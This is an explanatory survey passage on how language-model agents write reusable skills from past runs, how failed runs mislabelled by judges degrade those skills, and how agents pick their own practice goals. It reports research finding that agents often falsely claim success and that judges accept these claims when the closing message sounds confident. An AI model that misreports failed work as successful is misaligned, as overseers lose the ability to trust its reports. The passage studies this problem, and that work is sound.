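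Agents can also learn from failed runs. In *SkillRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model turns successes into strategies and failures into short lessons, each with a name and a note on when to use it. On text-based household tasks, the agent succeeded 89.9% of the time, compared with 77.6% for reinforcement learning without stored skills. *Skill1* (2026) trains an agent to choose, use and write skills, with task success as the only training signal.

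### When the judge accepts a failed run

Tasks outside a benchmark usually have no hand-written test of success. Wang, Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their agent sometimes learns from incorrect runs, and that the resulting workflows can make it perform worse.

Rerunning the task doesn't solve this problem if the same judge evaluates both runs. Suppose the agent in the earlier example reads only the first page of reviews and reports 1 instead of 2. If the judge accepts this answer, it will probably also accept a rerun that makes the same mistake. Rerunning can catch a program that doesn't work, but not a judge that uses the wrong criterion for success.

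Language-model agents often report success when they have failed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), false reports of success made up 75.8% of failures among AppWorld agents that explicitly signal when they have finished. Language-model judges tended to accept these reports because the agents' closing messages sounded confident. Simple statistical classifiers found four to eight times as many false reports as the best judge for the same amount of human checking.

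A judge's accuracy can depend heavily on its instructions and the information it receives. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted errors into correct runs at a simulated support desk. For four types of error that left the final reply unchanged, a judge given only the request and that reply seemed to detect between 34% and 76% of the errors. But it rejected the correct versions equally often, because the text it received was the same in both cases. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught every error of these types and accepted all 100 correct runs.

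Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, measured how failed runs affect the routines that a model writes. They collected successful and failed attempts at command-line tasks, had a model write a skill from five of them, and tested an agent with that skill on the same tasks. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26 tasks:

| Runs used to write the skill | Success rate |
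|---|---|
| No skill | 50.0% |
| 5 successes | 79.2% |
| 3 successes and 2 failures | 74.6% |
| 1 success and 4 failures | 69.2% |
| 5 failures | 47.7% |
| 3 successes and 2 failures, without labels | 40.0% |

Failures did limited harm here when the model had labels showing which runs had failed. Without labels, two failures among five runs made the skill worse than no skill. A judge that labels failures as successes could do even more damage, though the researchers did not test false labels. On another benchmark, even with labels, two of the four mixtures of successes and failures produced skills that left the same agent worse off than no skill.

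A single mislabelled run would have left the blocks-world agent with an empty goal, which is easy to notice. The same mistake can be harder to notice with a language model, because the model can still write a plausible routine from the mislabelled run.

### Does the agent discover a goal?

In these systems, the user or the benchmark provides the task in words, so the agent doesn't have to discover its final goal. At most, it discovers subgoals, such as finding a place before looking up its zip code.

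Even these subgoals depend partly on the language model's training data, not only on comparing successes. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues' system writes its programs from one run at a time, and so does the version of Agent Workflow Memory that learns as it works. A single run doesn't show that the search term "satisfied" should vary while the "Marketing" link should stay the same. The model can make this distinction because its training data contained many descriptions of websites and computer programs. Niekum and Barto's agent had no such background, so it needed examples from many tasks to learn which distances to ignore.

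The same background knowledge could help the robot in room A. If a language model received a report that the battery had started charging on a metal plate, it would probably suggest the plate as the goal rather than the room. This guess would be sensible, given what people have written about chargers, but the robot would still need to test it because the charger could be a wireless transmitter that covers the whole room.

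Models also sometimes keep incidental details from the original task when they save a routine. One workflow from the shopping website was described as finding "gaming accessories within a date range" because the original user wanted gaming accessories, although most of its steps would work for any product.

A program like `search_reviews` also contains no test of whether the right reviews have appeared. A language model can infer the intended result from the program's name and check the page against it. The goal therefore comes from the model's understanding of the name, and the program provides only the actions. Jiang, Huang and colleagues found a similar division when they analysed how skills affected their agents. In 65.7% of cases, the skill helped by providing a procedure to follow, and in only 4.5% by providing facts the agent lacked.

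### Agents that choose their own goals

Other researchers have removed the user's task and let the agent choose what to practise. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, using the kitchen of ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of elementary science. Their agent used a small neural network rather than a large language model. Its goals were phrases such as "a substance called water", and it reached a goal when that phrase appeared in the room's description.

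After each run, a program called the social peer listed any of 14 relevant goals that the agent had reached, even by accident. The agent could then choose these goals in later runs. The hardest goals involved freezing or boiling water, so the agent had to get some water first. These are average scores over ten repeats:

| Version | All goals | Hard goals |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the 14 relevant goals | 71.9 | 50.5 |
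| No feedback on goals reached by accident | 4.2 | 0 |
| Feedback on every possible goal | 0 | 0 |
| Relevant feedback and extra exploration | 77.8 | 55.5 |
| The same, with a preference for goals of medium difficulty | 87.3 | 76.4 |

When the agent received feedback on every goal, it collected about 50,000 goals, many involving containers inside other containers. Runs that reached the 14 relevant goals became a tiny part of its training data. The researchers stopped this version halfway through the planned training, when it had still learned nothing useful. The social peer therefore determined which of the agent's many effects were worth pursuing, as a need would. The preference for medium difficulty improved the agent's choices only among the goals the peer selected, and the size of that benefit is uncertain because scores on the hard goals varied widely between repeats.

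In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) used a real but small language model and a much larger set of 25,000 goals. In their text world, Little-Zoo, the agent can pick up objects, grow plants with water and feed the plants to animals. About 80% of the goals were impossible because a necessary object was missing, and only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore.

The agent preferred goals on which it was making learning progress. Trying all 25,000 repeatedly would take too long, so the model learned to predict its chance of success at each one. The estimated progress on goal *g* is

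|*C*(*g*) − *C*′(*g*)|

where *C* is the current prediction and *C*′ is an earlier one. Practising one goal also changes the predictions for similar goals, because the model represents them in similar ways.

After 500,000 runs, the MAGELLAN agent was the only one without expert-made groups of goals that had reached 90% success in every category. An agent given these groups learned faster, partly because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group. MAGELLAN had to learn that grouping itself. By the end of training, its internal representation mostly separated impossible goals from possible ones and placed goals of the same kind together. On goals it had never practised, its predicted success rates were off by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 53 for a method that tracked each goal separately.

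MAGELLAN discovered which goals it could learn, but the researchers supplied all the goals and the test of success. Learning progress also gave the agent no basis for preferring useful goals to useless ones.

Larger language models can write new goals in plain language. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) points out that such goals still depend on how people built the agent and on its standing instructions, even when those instructions are very vague. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that current agents mostly explore by varying their output at random. To count as curious, an agent would have to predict how its environment responds, seek experiences that improve those predictions, and remember what it learned.

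In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each. The agents had no task, but their instructions described them as curious and easily bored. They climbed hills, built towers, went bowling and laid out constellations in blocks. These are familiar human activities, so the ideas probably came from the model's training.

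Some of what the agents learned was specific to the island. One agent found that throwing a rock hard enough produced new blocks. All but one recorded a combination of jumping and moving that let them reach high platforms, and the remaining agent never reached a high platform.

The researchers then set the agents four tasks, such as building the tallest possible tower in a limited time. The experienced agents generally did better than new ones. When the researchers deleted a technique from an agent's memory, the agent did worse at the task that required it, so the written records caused at least part of the improvement.

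The records also contained mistakes. One agent had recorded as fact that the rock could not be placed, and discovered the error only when it tried again at a greater height. In the later tests, deleting a false belief from memory improved performance.
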